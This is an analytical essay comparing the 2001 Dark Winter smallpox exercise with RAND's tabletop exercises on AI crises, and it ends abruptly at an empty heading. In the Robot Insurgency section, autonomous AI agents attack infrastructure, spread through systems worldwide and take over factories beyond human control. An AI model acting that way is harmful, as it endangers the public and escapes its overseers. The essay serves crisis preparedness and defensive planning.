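# Operation Dark Winter (2001) as a model for AI crisis tabletop exercises

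## What Dark Winter was and how its three meetings ran

Dark Winter was a bioterrorism exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. Mostly former US officials played the National Security Council (NSC), where the president and senior officials decide on security matters, and tried to manage a fictional smallpox attack. The scenario covered two weeks of December 2002. By the end, smallpox had reached 25 states and the vaccine had run out. The organisers stopped the exercise while the epidemic was still growing.

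Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which people play assigned roles and decide how to respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. Participants don't move real patients or supplies. Full-scale exercises come closer to this. *Lessons Learned from a Full-Scale Bioterrorism Exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) describes one from May 2000, in which officials and the staff of three Denver hospitals spent four days responding to a simulated release of plague. A tabletop exercise tests only what the people in charge would decide with the information they have.

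Anyone copying Dark Winter for another kind of crisis, such as one involving AI, needs to know how much of the bad ending came from the players and how much the designers had written in advance. The script survives and several players testified to Congress, so the two can be roughly separated.

### Who organised it and who played

The idea came from John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the organisers' summary, the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, four people designed and wrote the exercise. Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby worked at a Johns Hopkins University centre that studied defence against biological weapons, and Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier came from ANSER, a non-profit research institute. All four also served as controllers, who deliver briefings and move the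 scenario forward. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, in Oklahoma City, provided funding. At a House hearing on 23 July 2001 (House Committee on Government Reform, *Combating Terrorism*, 2002), Hamre named a second funder, the McCormick Tribune Foundation, and added that neither a contractor nor the government had paid.

Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president. David Gergen, a former presidential adviser, played his national security adviser. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the directors of the CIA and the FBI, jobs they had once held. John White played the defense secretary, Frank Wisner the secretary of state and George Terwilliger the attorney general. Margaret Hamburg, a former New York City health commissioner, played the health secretary. Jerome Hauer, who had run the city's emergency management, played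 the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Frank Keating, the sitting governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Four journalists from NBC, CBS, the BBC and *The New York Times* and one freelancer came to question the president.

Andrew Lakoff writes in *Unprepared*, a book on global health emergencies, that the organisers wanted participants who knew how officials would react, but also people whose account of the experience other officials would believe. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, says the aim was to shock influential people in Washington, and quotes O'Toole as saying that it "succeeded magnificently."

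### How the controllers ran the room

The players sat at a long table in the pit of an indoor amphitheatre, under stage lighting, while several dozen observers watched from the dark. Organisers gave the players new information during the exercise, known as injects, through briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips, according to the final script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001).

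Controllers gave many of the briefings in character. Larsen played the deputy national security adviser, and Inglesby played a special assistant to Hamburg. O'Toole played the chair of the Deputies Committee, the second-ranking officials who prepare decisions for the NSC, and presented option papers with the arguments for and against each choice. So the people who had invented the crisis also drew up the possible responses, and they presented them as trusted staff.

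Memos went to individual players, so that no one at the table had all the facts. Only the secretary of state received the list of foreign vaccine stocks. Woolsey got satellite reports of deserted villages around a suspected Iraqi biological research site. Terwilliger got a summary of emergency legal powers, which included martial rule and the suspension of habeas corpus. Each player decided what to do with the memos they received.

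The video clips imitated television news. In one, a smallpox expert warns of "a very dark winter in America". The players also had to deal with the media. Nunn and a few colleagues left the first meeting to deliver a statement in a press room, and the script set aside 35 minutes for a presidential press conference after the second.

Dark Winter had no opposing team. Lakoff points out that in RAND's political exercises of the 1960s, a red team played the enemy and responded to the American side's moves. In Dark Winter, the attackers had finished before the first meeting began, and the players faced a virus.

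Nunn and Keating opened the first meeting with remarks the designers had written for them. Keating told the House subcommittee that after those remarks "there was no script whatsoever" for what the players said. The events they were reacting to, however, were scripted.

### 9 December: dividing twelve million doses

In the scenario, the players had met to discuss Iraq, whose forces had moved into offensive positions near the Kuwaiti border. A memo gave them several options for the size of an American deployment to the Gulf. Then Gergen showed a clip from an Oklahoma City television station. Nunn announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed smallpox there, and that someone had presumably released it on purpose, since the disease no longer exists in nature.

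O'Toole reported 20 confirmed cases, all in Oklahoma City, and 30 more suspected ones in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. Inglesby said the disease kills at least 30% of those who catch it and has no treatment. Symptoms appear 9 to 17 days after infection, and the vaccine saves lives only if given within three or four days of exposure. The attack was presumed to have happened on 1 December, so by the script's own facts it was already too late to protect anyone infected that day, and vaccination could help only the people they might infect next. About 80% of Americans were susceptible.

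The country had 12 million doses. Keating's scripted opening had him wanting to promise vaccine to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours, which would have used up more than a quarter of the stock in one state. O'Toole offered the council three ways to share it out:

| Option | Who gets vaccine | Doses left |
|---|---|---|
| Directed vaccination | Patients' contacts and key personnel in states with cases; 2.5 million doses held for the military | 8.9 million |
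| Citywide | All residents of Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Philadelphia, plus contacts and essential personnel from outside them; 2.5 million held for the military; 500,000 for further states once they have cases | 6.1 million |
| Citywide, and all states now | The same three cities and military reserve; 125,000 doses to every state at once | 1.4 million |

Directed vaccination is a form of ring vaccination, which means vaccinating the contacts of known cases instead of the whole population. Health workers had used ring vaccination to eradicate smallpox. The deputies argued that it would put vaccine where the risk was highest, save the remaining doses, and look rational and fair. But tracing contacts is hard work, and anyone the tracers miss may die. Most of the public would also go unvaccinated and know it.

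The citywide plan was meant to create what the slides called a "firebreak", a block of immune people in each affected city, which would reduce anxiety there and the danger from a missed contact. But the government could not do the same for the next city, and health workers would still have to trace contacts. Sending doses to every state at once would also treat the country evenly and let a newly hit state start vaccinating immediately, but it would run down the stockpile and give governors control of the vaccine. Under all three plans, it was unclear how the public would react to the military's share.

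The numbers mostly add up. Directed vaccination uses 3.1 million doses, including 2.5 million for the military. The three cities had about 3 million residents, which accounts for most of the further drop to 6.1 million. The last figure, 1.4 million, looks like a mistake, because sending 125,000 doses to each of the other 47 states would have left only about 0.2 million. Sending 100,000 to each would have left 1.4 million. Either way, that plan nearly emptied the stockpile on the first night.

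The script contains only what controllers told the players, so this account of the council's choice relies on testimony. Hamre told the House subcommittee that the council ordered a ring strategy, with doses set aside for first responders and new outbreaks. That is closest to directed vaccination. The council also decided to speed up vaccine production and asked the secretary of state to look for supplies abroad.

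The argument was over who counted as the front line. Nunn recalled that his defense secretary demanded something like 3 million doses for the armed forces. His first instinct was to agree, but after "10 seconds reflection" he put local health officials in the three affected states first. He made this choice without knowing the size of the attack. In the designers' scenario, there had been one successful release, in Oklahoma, and two botched ones, in Atlanta and Philadelphia, but the players did not learn this on the first night. When Nunn asked whether smallpox might already be everywhere, he was told it might.

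### 15 December: the vaccine runs down

The next morning the controllers moved the calendar forward six days. There were now 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 people had died. Only 1.25 million doses remained. (Hamre's testimony has the vaccine already gone and the disease in more than 20 states by this point; the script's figures are the ones on the players' slides.)

O'Toole's briefing explained where the missing vaccine had gone. On 9 and 10 December, only contacts, essential personnel and the military received it. On 11 December, with cases rising and political pressure growing, Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania got a million doses each, and twelve more states got 500,000 each. Another 1.75 million went to the armed forces and the National Guard, bringing the total to 10.75 million and leaving 1.25 million of the original 12 million doses.

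O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, write that the organisers worked the players' decisions into the exercise "to the extent possible", so that key ones affected how the scenario evolved and came out. There are signs of this in how the vaccine was distributed. The first two days of vaccination followed the ring strategy, and the military received less than the 2.5 million doses in all three options, which may reflect Nunn's priorities. The council's reserve for fresh outbreaks could explain the shipments to the twelve other states. But Hamre's list of decisions doesn't include sending a million doses to each of the first three states. That change of policy happened between meetings, and it undid the main advantage of the option the players had picked. Lakoff argues that no decision could have averted disaster, because the designers' assumptions ruled it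 out. The two accounts are compatible, since players could change details along the way but could not stop the vaccine from running out.

Participants also learned from the briefing that 20 of Oklahoma's 138 hospitals had closed, a riot at a Philadelphia vaccination site had killed two people, and many countries had closed their borders to Americans without proof of vaccination. The designers put the secretary of state in hospital, and a deputy took his seat. With so little vaccine left, the deputies recommended compulsory isolation of patients, voluntary home isolation of their contacts, federal travel restrictions and penalties for spreading dangerous information.

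The sharpest argument of the exercise began after Gergen read out an inject, a statement from the fictional governor of Texas, who had ordered his National Guard to help close the border with Oklahoma. Nunn's security advisers told him to put the Texas Guard under federal command. When a governor objected, the attorney general replied that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865. Nunn still refused, reasoning that Guardsmen who believed they were protecting their families might ignore a federal order, leaving him with anarchy. Instead, he kept sending Keating out of the room to talk to the Texas governor.

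Keating was not a neutral envoy, because he had closed Oklahoma's airports and roads to everything but essential supplies and personnel. When one of the generals asked what authority he had to do that, he answered that he was the governor. None of this was scripted, so it is some of the best evidence Dark Winter produced about how officials behave. Its effect is harder to judge. The violence along the Texas border had died down by the next meeting, which fits Nunn's decision but would have fitted the opposite decision about as well.

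### 22 December: no vaccine left

The last meeting was set a week later in the scenario, when there were 16,000 cases in 25 states. Most had been reported in the previous 48 hours, as people infected by the first victims began to fall ill. A thousand people had died, and the briefing attributed 200 deaths to the vaccine. The Johns Hopkins script lists cases in 10 foreign countries, while the Center for Health Security gives 15.

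No vaccine remained, even after deliveries from Britain and Russia, and new American production was at least four weeks away. Contact tracing had become "effectively impossible" because, at 100 contacts per case, there were 1.6 million people to find. O'Toole showed a projection in which cases grew tenfold with each generation of infection, though her notes described the numbers as highly speculative.

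The players still had no proof of who was responsible. A memo to Woolsey and Sessions relayed an Iraqi defector's claim that Iraq had arranged the attack through intermediaries. The intelligence was "highly credible", but no forensic evidence supported it. Half an hour before the end, everyone received the text of anonymous letters to three newspapers. The writers demanded that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf within a week, threatened further attacks with anthrax, plague and smallpox, and enclosed a genetic fingerprint that matched the epidemic strain.

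Hamre's testimony lists no decisions from this meeting. He said only that the council was confronting the likelihood that it would have to restrain citizens by force. The organisers then ended play and moved to a debrief, with the outbreak still not under control. Christopher Shays, who chaired the House hearing, said he had felt as if he were in the middle of a film and had asked his staff how the players finally got the outbreak under control.

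### What the players and organisers concluded

Nunn testified that he had to face the press on the first night with almost no facts, even though he needed to be candid and avoid having to reverse himself within days. He told Woolsey that he had received plenty of policy advice from him "and not one ounce of intelligence". He described a conflict between health officials and law enforcement, which he settled in favour of health. He also argued that the market would never pay for spare hospital beds or for vaccine that might go unused, so government would have to. He summed up by saying that the exercise was only a test, but "our lack of preparation is a real emergency".

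O'Toole drew a further lesson from the players themselves. In the Senate Committee on Armed Services' *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002), the transcript of a hearing on 25 October 2001, she recalls John White saying that epidemics were so foreign to him that he was very tentative in his decisions for a good part of the exercise. O'Toole and colleagues list leaders' unfamiliarity with bioterrorism first among their lessons. It rests on what a player said about his own conduct, so it owes less to the assumed size of the outbreak than most of what people took from Dark Winter. Oddly, it is not one of the five official findings on the organisers' page, which are these:

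1. A biological attack could threaten vital national security interests, through mass casualties, civil disorder, loss of confidence in government and reduced freedom to act abroad. Here the organisers were largely restating their scenario, since they had written in the casualties and the riots.
2. Existing organisations were poorly suited to managing such an attack, with "fault lines" between levels of government, between agencies, and between the public and private sectors. The quarrel over the Texas Guard supports this directly. The designers supplied the provocation, but the players supplied the disagreement.
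3. Hospitals, public health agencies and vaccine makers had no surge capacity, meaning no ability to expand quickly in an emergency. Inglesby had told the players so on the first night, which makes it an input to the exercise. The evidence for it lay in the real health system, as Hauer and Hamburg told the House subcommittee from their own experience of running services in New York.
4. Dealing with the media would be an immediate and major challenge at every level of government. Nunn's trouble with his first press statement bears this out.
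5. Containing a contagious weapon would raise serious ethical, political, cultural, operational and legal problems. The players met these once the vaccine ran short and isolation was the main tool left. Nunn's difficulty was that he might have to confine citizens to their homes at gunpoint, and, as he told the subcommittee, "you don't know who to isolate".

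## The epidemic assumptions and the smallpox policy that followed

Dark Winter ended with 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths. The larger figures quoted afterwards, three million infected and a million dead, come from a projection that Tara O'Toole showed at the last meeting. The projection assumed that each infected person would infect 10 others on average, and this transmission rate became the most disputed number in the exercise.

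### How 3,000 cases became three million

The projection counted cases in generations. The 3,000 people whom the attackers infected were the first generation, the people who caught smallpox from them were the second, and so on. A third of the patients in each generation died.

| Generation | Ends | Cases shown to players | Deaths shown to players | Illustration: cases at a rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
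| 1 | 17 December | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 3 January | 30,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 20 January | 300,000 | 100,000 | 27,000 |
| 4 | 6 February | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The last column is an illustration that was not part of the exercise. It keeps the designers' 3,000 starting cases but lowers the rate from 10 to 3. The cases have multiplied three times by the fourth generation, so that generation has 3,000 × 3³ new cases instead of 3,000 × 10³, a reduction by a factor of about 37. Both versions assume that nothing people do slows the disease.

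O'Toole warned in her notes that these numbers were highly speculative, but not everyone repeated the warning. Duffy (2003) opened a magazine account of the exercise by saying that a million Americans were dead within seven weeks.

The transmission rate affected the exercise less than the argument over it suggests. On 15 December all 2,000 known cases came from the original attacks, and the second generation was not due until about 20 December. So 10.75 million doses of vaccine were gone before person-to-person spread had added any cases to the count. The size of the attack, the small stockpile and the political pressure the designers wrote in were enough to exhaust the supply. The rate shaped only the last meeting. At a rate of 3, with the same share of the second generation already ill, the players would have faced roughly 7,000 cases on 22 December instead of 16,000, still with no vaccine.

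### Why the designers chose 10

According to Duffy, the designers looked at 34 outbreaks in which someone had carried smallpox into a country otherwise free of it. Of these, 24 happened in winter, when the disease spreads most easily, and six of the 24 resembled the conditions of the exercise. Those six had between 10 and 19 second-generation cases, so the designers regarded 10 as conservative. They also argued that Americans travelled a lot, few American doctors had ever seen smallpox, and routine vaccination had stopped 30 years earlier. O'Toole gave the players a higher figure, telling them that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others.

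Lakoff gives a less charitable account, in which the designers modelled the exercise on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because its transmission rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. The two accounts give Yugoslavia different weight, but in both the transmission rate of 10 comes from outbreaks that went unusually badly.

In the Yugoslav outbreak, the assumed rate of 10 new infections per case looks reasonable only for the period before doctors recognised the disease. A man returning from a pilgrimage to Mecca infected 11 people, and while the disease went unrecognised, those 11 led to about 140 more cases, or nearly 13 each. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) puts the whole outbreak at 174 infections. That leaves about two dozen after doctors identified the disease and the government imposed a quarantine and vaccinated the country,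 so the rate had fallen far below 1.

The Yugoslav figures support a rate of 10 new infections per case while smallpox is spreading unnoticed. In Dark Winter, the government knew of the outbreak by 9 December. According to the script's incubation period, most of the 3,000 victims had not yet developed the rash that would make them contagious. Keeping the rate at 10 until February assumes that two months of emergency measures did nothing to slow transmission. In the designers' favour, the players had run out of vaccine, whereas Yugoslavia got enough for its 20 million people.

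Barrett makes a different complaint, that the Yugoslav rate reflected neglected public health as well as the virus. Kosovo had 5% of Yugoslavia's population but 71% of the cases. Its clinics and roads were worse than those in the rest of the country, and in some villages up to 30% of people were unvaccinated. Even there, the first patient infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 people in his household. Barrett also writes that the players did not know the assumptions behind the epidemic, and that the briefings did not highlight outbreaks that officials had contained quickly.

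### Lower estimates

A few months after the exercise, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues published a CDC model in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001). It started with 100 infected people and a transmission rate of 3, which they called "notably higher than most historical averages". The model moved patients day by day through incubation, early fever, rash and recovery. Quarantine removed a fixed share of the people with a rash each day, and vaccination lowered the transmission rate.

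Quarantine alone stopped the outbreak only if health workers isolated at least half of the visibly ill every day. Vaccination alone ended it within a year only if it cut transmission to 0.85 new infections per case or fewer. Combining the two required less of each. Isolating 25% of the visibly ill each day, while vaccination cut transmission by about a third, ended the outbreak after about 4,200 cases and 365 days.

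The figures of 4,200 and three million aren't directly comparable because the two scenarios start from very different attacks. Cases in this kind of model grow in proportion to the number first infected, so Dark Winter's 3,000 initial victims would imply about 126,000 cases over the year (an extrapolation, not a result from the paper). Meltzer and colleagues also assume that vaccination takes effect immediately, which they acknowledge may overstate its benefit.

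With no response at all, ten initial infections and a transmission rate of 3, the model produced 2.2 million cases in 180 days and 774 billion in a year. The second figure is more than a hundred times the number of people alive, because the model never runs out of people to infect. Even a rate of 3 therefore leads to a very large epidemic if nobody acts. To stop it, the authorities have to get the rate below 1, which is much easier when it starts low. They have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections if the rate starts at 3, and more than nine-tenths if it starts at 10.

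*Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) later provided the best historical evidence. It covered 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War and measured how many people the first patients infected. The median was 2, with a range of 0 to 38. If each patient in Dark Winter had infected two others on average, the fourth generation would have been 24,000 cases.

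The spread in those numbers is more useful than the overall median. The first patients typically infected one person in outbreaks that stayed in the community and 12 in hospital outbreaks. The median was 1 where doctors recognised the first case, 5 where they missed it, and 15 where they missed it in a hospital. Rates of 10 or more did occur, but mostly in wards where nobody knew there was smallpox. Authorities controlled all 30 outbreaks for which there are detailed records, generally through isolation and ring vaccination.

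These figures could be too high or too low. Bhatnagar and colleagues suspect that many small outbreaks went unpublished, which would make the true median lower. But most adults in those countries had been vaccinated in childhood, and the outbreaks usually began with one traveller rather than thousands of victims in three cities. Estimates for populations without that protection are higher. *Vaccination and Clinical Severity*, a later modelling paper, "crudely" assumes a rate of 5 before any intervention and cites a published estimate of 6.85. A rate of 10 was therefore high but not absurd for an unvaccinated country.

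### Lane's objection about isolation

J. Michael Lane, who had run the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, objected in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that smallpox patients had rarely infected more than two or three people, mostly through prolonged contact. Patients can't pass the virus on until they have symptoms, and by then, Lane said, they usually feel too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that the sick would not be effectively isolated.

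This is not quite what the players heard. Inglesby told them on the first night that isolating patients prevents transmission. At the second meeting the deputies recommended compulsory isolation. Duffy reports that the council adopted it, but Barrett says the council left isolation policy to the states. The designers also wrote problems with isolation into the scenario: hospitals had too few isolation rooms, contacts ignored requests to stay at home, and Georgia's governor abandoned a plan for a single smallpox hospital after the hospitals involved resisted in court.

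Lane's point is much stronger against the projection, in which each generation of cases was ten times larger than the last whatever the council decided about isolation. The designers can defend the 22 December figures, since the first victims had begun spreading the disease before the council ordered anything. The February figures are hard to defend except as a worst case.

In testimony published by NTI, a security organisation he co-founded, Nunn called the exercise "a simulation of a worst-case scenario". Supporters of a high transmission rate could also point to Meschede, in Germany, where a man hospitalised with smallpox infected 19 people in 1970, one of whom had only stepped briefly into the lobby. The patient had a cough, which is rare in smallpox and made him far more contagious. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, which helped organise the exercise, argued more broadly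 in its summary that smallpox had never broken out in a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as the modern American one. That is true, so nobody could be sure of the rate. The summary's web page now carries a notice describing the modelling inputs as fictional.

### How the exercise persuaded people

Part of the designers' stated aim, which Lakoff quotes, was "to catalyze actions that would improve prevention and response strategies". He explains that they thought an exercise would do this better than another report because advocates of biodefence had faced two problems in the late 1990s. Defence officials did not think of disease as a security matter, and nobody could say how likely a large biological attack was, since none had ever happened.

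An exercise gets around the second problem because it starts with the attack, so the players never have to ask whether one will happen. Dark Winter's players spent two days finding out what the country lacked, and in Lakoff's reading the design guided them towards weaknesses that specialists had already identified, such as the shortage of vaccine. The players then told Congress about it from experience. Rose (2006), in *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?*, describes the same thinking across American biodefence in these years. Officials could not calculate the odds of an attack, so they planned around the country's vulnerabilities instead.

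For this reason, exercises can show that a problem would be serious, but they are a poor guide to how much to spend on it. A 2003 RAND model, summarised in Relias Media's *Literature Review*, did account for likelihood. The researchers took six scenarios, from a hoax to an attack on ten airports, and asked how probable an attack had to be before vaccinating in advance would prevent more deaths than it caused. They expected vaccination to kill 25 health workers, or 482 people if the government extended it to the public. They supported vaccinating health workers but opposed vaccinating everyone else.

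### From the exercise to the vaccine order

There is good evidence that Dark Winter reached powerful people. Lakoff lists Vice President Dick Cheney, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge and congressional leaders among those briefed. The briefings included a video of the simulated outbreak. Scientific American reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to the exercise several times. According to Pitt Med, Cheney watched the tapes soon after September 11 and asked for a briefing.

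It is harder to establish whether Dark Winter changed what officials did. Pitt Med says that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of O'Toole and others briefing Cheney in September 2001, and that the country later had 300 million doses, enough for everyone. If those dates are right, the anthrax letters can't explain the order, because they came to light in October, but the September 11 attacks could. The magazine was also profiling O'Toole's new centre at its own university, so it is not a disinterested source. The government had also wanted more vaccine before the exercise. The exercise script, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, mentions a CDC contract for 40 million doses, with the first deliveries due in 2004. At most, the evidence suggests that the briefing may have helped to enlarge and speed up a purchase already under way.

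Rose reports that civilian biodefence spending at the Department of Health and Human Services rose from $271 million to nearly $3 billion between 2001 and 2002, and treats the anthrax letters as the catalyst. Dark Winter had given officials a list of things to buy, but Rose found roughly the same list in many other documents from those years.

### The vaccination campaign

On 13 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination programme. By coincidence, the date falls between the first and second meetings in the Dark Winter scenario. Barrett writes that the designers' briefings won support for such a campaign, but his only source for this is SourceWatch, a wiki.

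Instead, officials in nearly twenty interviews with Rose consistently linked the decision to start a smallpox vaccination programme to fears that Iraq had biological weapons and might use them in a coming war. In June 2001 the CDC's vaccine advisory committee had recommended vaccinating only laboratory workers before an attack, and ring vaccination after one. As late as November 2001, just after the anthrax attacks, the CDC's senior adviser on smallpox said that vaccinating health workers in advance was not part of its strategy. In February 2002 the health department asked the committee to reconsider. A senior CDC official told Rose that the White House had already decided to have a programme. Rose warns that few documents record how the White House reached its decision.

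The Dark Winter scenario had also implicated Iraq, and Nunn had told Congress that emergency workers would need to be vaccinated in advance. These similarities are weak evidence that the exercise influenced the policy, because suspicion of Iraq was common in Washington, and Lane, who thought the exercise unrealistic, also wanted to vaccinate a core group of about 40,000 responders.

The government planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox in 30 days, then up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and finally any members of the public who asked. The CDC began shipping vaccine in late January 2003. Nearly a month later, states had given 7,000 doses, but the government still opened the second stage in March.

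Health workers had reasons to refuse the vaccine. The federal government had left compensation for vaccine injuries to state schemes, many of which resisted paying, and several unions advised their members against taking part. In March, reports began to arrive of heart attacks, inflammation of the heart muscle and other heart problems. The CDC eventually reported more than 50 heart complications, although the vaccine probably did not cause the most serious ones. States started pausing their programmes in April, and by June the campaign had in effect ended. It had vaccinated 38,257 civilian health workers, which was under 8% of the first target but close to the number Lane had wanted. Rose found in 2006 that the programme had never officially closed.

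## How AI crisis exercises for officials are run and what they found

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players worked through a fictional AI crisis in two hours with no preparation, whereas Dark Winter took two days. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. "Day After" is an older RAND format in which players act as senior officials responding to a crisis that has just happened.

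Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They think it will more likely make policy during crises, so RAND runs the series to find out what officials would need in one. American biodefence planners reasoned similarly around 2001.

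By late 2025 the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, one of the RAND researchers involved. The runs averaged about 13 players each and took more than 1,400 player hours in total.

### How a Day After AGI exercise works

Between ten and 16 players usually sit as the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level meeting, which the president does not normally attend. A controller, whom RAND calls the facilitator, plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Players speak for the interests of their assigned department but don't have to imitate anyone who has held the post. The exercise then goes as follows:

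1. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, using fictional intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions.
2. The controller leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, which of the options from its staff it should choose, and what might go wrong.
3. The story jumps forward. The expert describes a new stage of the crisis, usually a worse one, and the players discuss that.
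4. The players look back at their first round of advice. In some runs they also work out what the government could have done beforehand.

The organisers write both stages in advance, so the players' advice in the first doesn't change the second. Nobody plays the president, so the group gives advice but no one has to make the final choice. In Dark Winter, Nunn played the president and decided how to divide up the smallpox vaccine.

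Notetakers record the questions central to the discussion, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wished existed. RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs and turn them into an after-action report. The notetakers also record needs that the discussion only implied, which leaves the analysts much room for interpretation.

### Who played Robot Insurgency

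RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. The designers wanted one story that covered both a huge AI-enabled cyberattack and a loss of human control over AI. Small changes between runs sharpened the discussion. The players were a mixed group:

| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
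|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The former officials included deputy secretaries, and the serving ones came from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. But only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the last run. When Smith and colleagues write that "participants" wanted something, they are mostly describing analysts. The points that came up in all four runs deserve the most weight, because the players in one of those runs were all current or former officials.

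### The first turn: an attack by someone unknown

The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is behind them. The committee has to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

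The players' advice depended on which suspect they believed in:

- **China.** Players said this would be an act of war. They favoured an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** The United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **An AI agent acting on its own** (a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human instructions). Washington would need China's help quickly, to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

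The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Smith and colleagues' first conclusion therefore concerns rapid attribution, the ability to establish quickly who carried out an attack. The designers had hidden the attacker's identity, so the players were bound to spend time on it, but the players themselves worked out how badly the responses conflict. In the scenario, a wrong guess could start a war with a country whose help the United States needed.

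Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Every group worried about further attacks. Players said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if that action was itself disruptive.

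In all four runs, players doubted that the government could carry out a mass shutdown of connected machines. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what to unplug first, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also asked what a shutdown would do to the economy and society.

### The second turn: nobody is in control

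A week later in the scenario, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. This may not have been a complete surprise, since RAND's outline of the first turn already has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents".

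Players in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also called international cooperation vital, including with China. Players wanted officials to set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis, but they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

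Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians should help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck systems the country would need for its recovery.

One group noticed that officials might not be able to trust their phones or email, because the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. All four groups had recommended responses that required coordination with companies, allies and civil society, and much of that advice would have been hard to carry out without secure communications.

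Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue agent had spread this far. Their conclusion is weak evidence about the real odds, because the designers decided how far the agent spread.

### What the government lacked

Smith and colleagues name three priorities: the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

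Players wanted the government to establish quickly where an AI agent came from, who owned it and whether the attack was an accident. This was partly a staffing problem because much of the expertise is in private companies. Players suggested building a government team or arranging in advance to call on AI labs. The government would also need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks.

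Players in every run wanted backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted to shut down selected machines without turning everything off, which would require the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, including some companies abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became widespread.

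Players wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that was neither a state nor a person. In every run, some also wanted a plan for developing AI cyberdefences while under attack.

The players did not have to work within a budget, so they produced a list of things that would be nice to have, with little indication of what to buy first. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario after giving players either one of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, or a ready-made playbook to criticise. That would be a better test because it could show whether the new capability changes the advice.

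### An AGI race and a pandemic

Other scenarios in the series show how much players' advice depends on what they already believe. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted more aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The exercise could not determine which group was right about AGI.

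*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise closest in subject to Dark Winter. RAND ran it ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI only strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, when to threaten or escalate against an adversary, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help in any serious epidemic, even if the players had misjudged AI. They also wanted closer monitoring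 of who was acquiring the technology, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

### European officials and a model their government had funded

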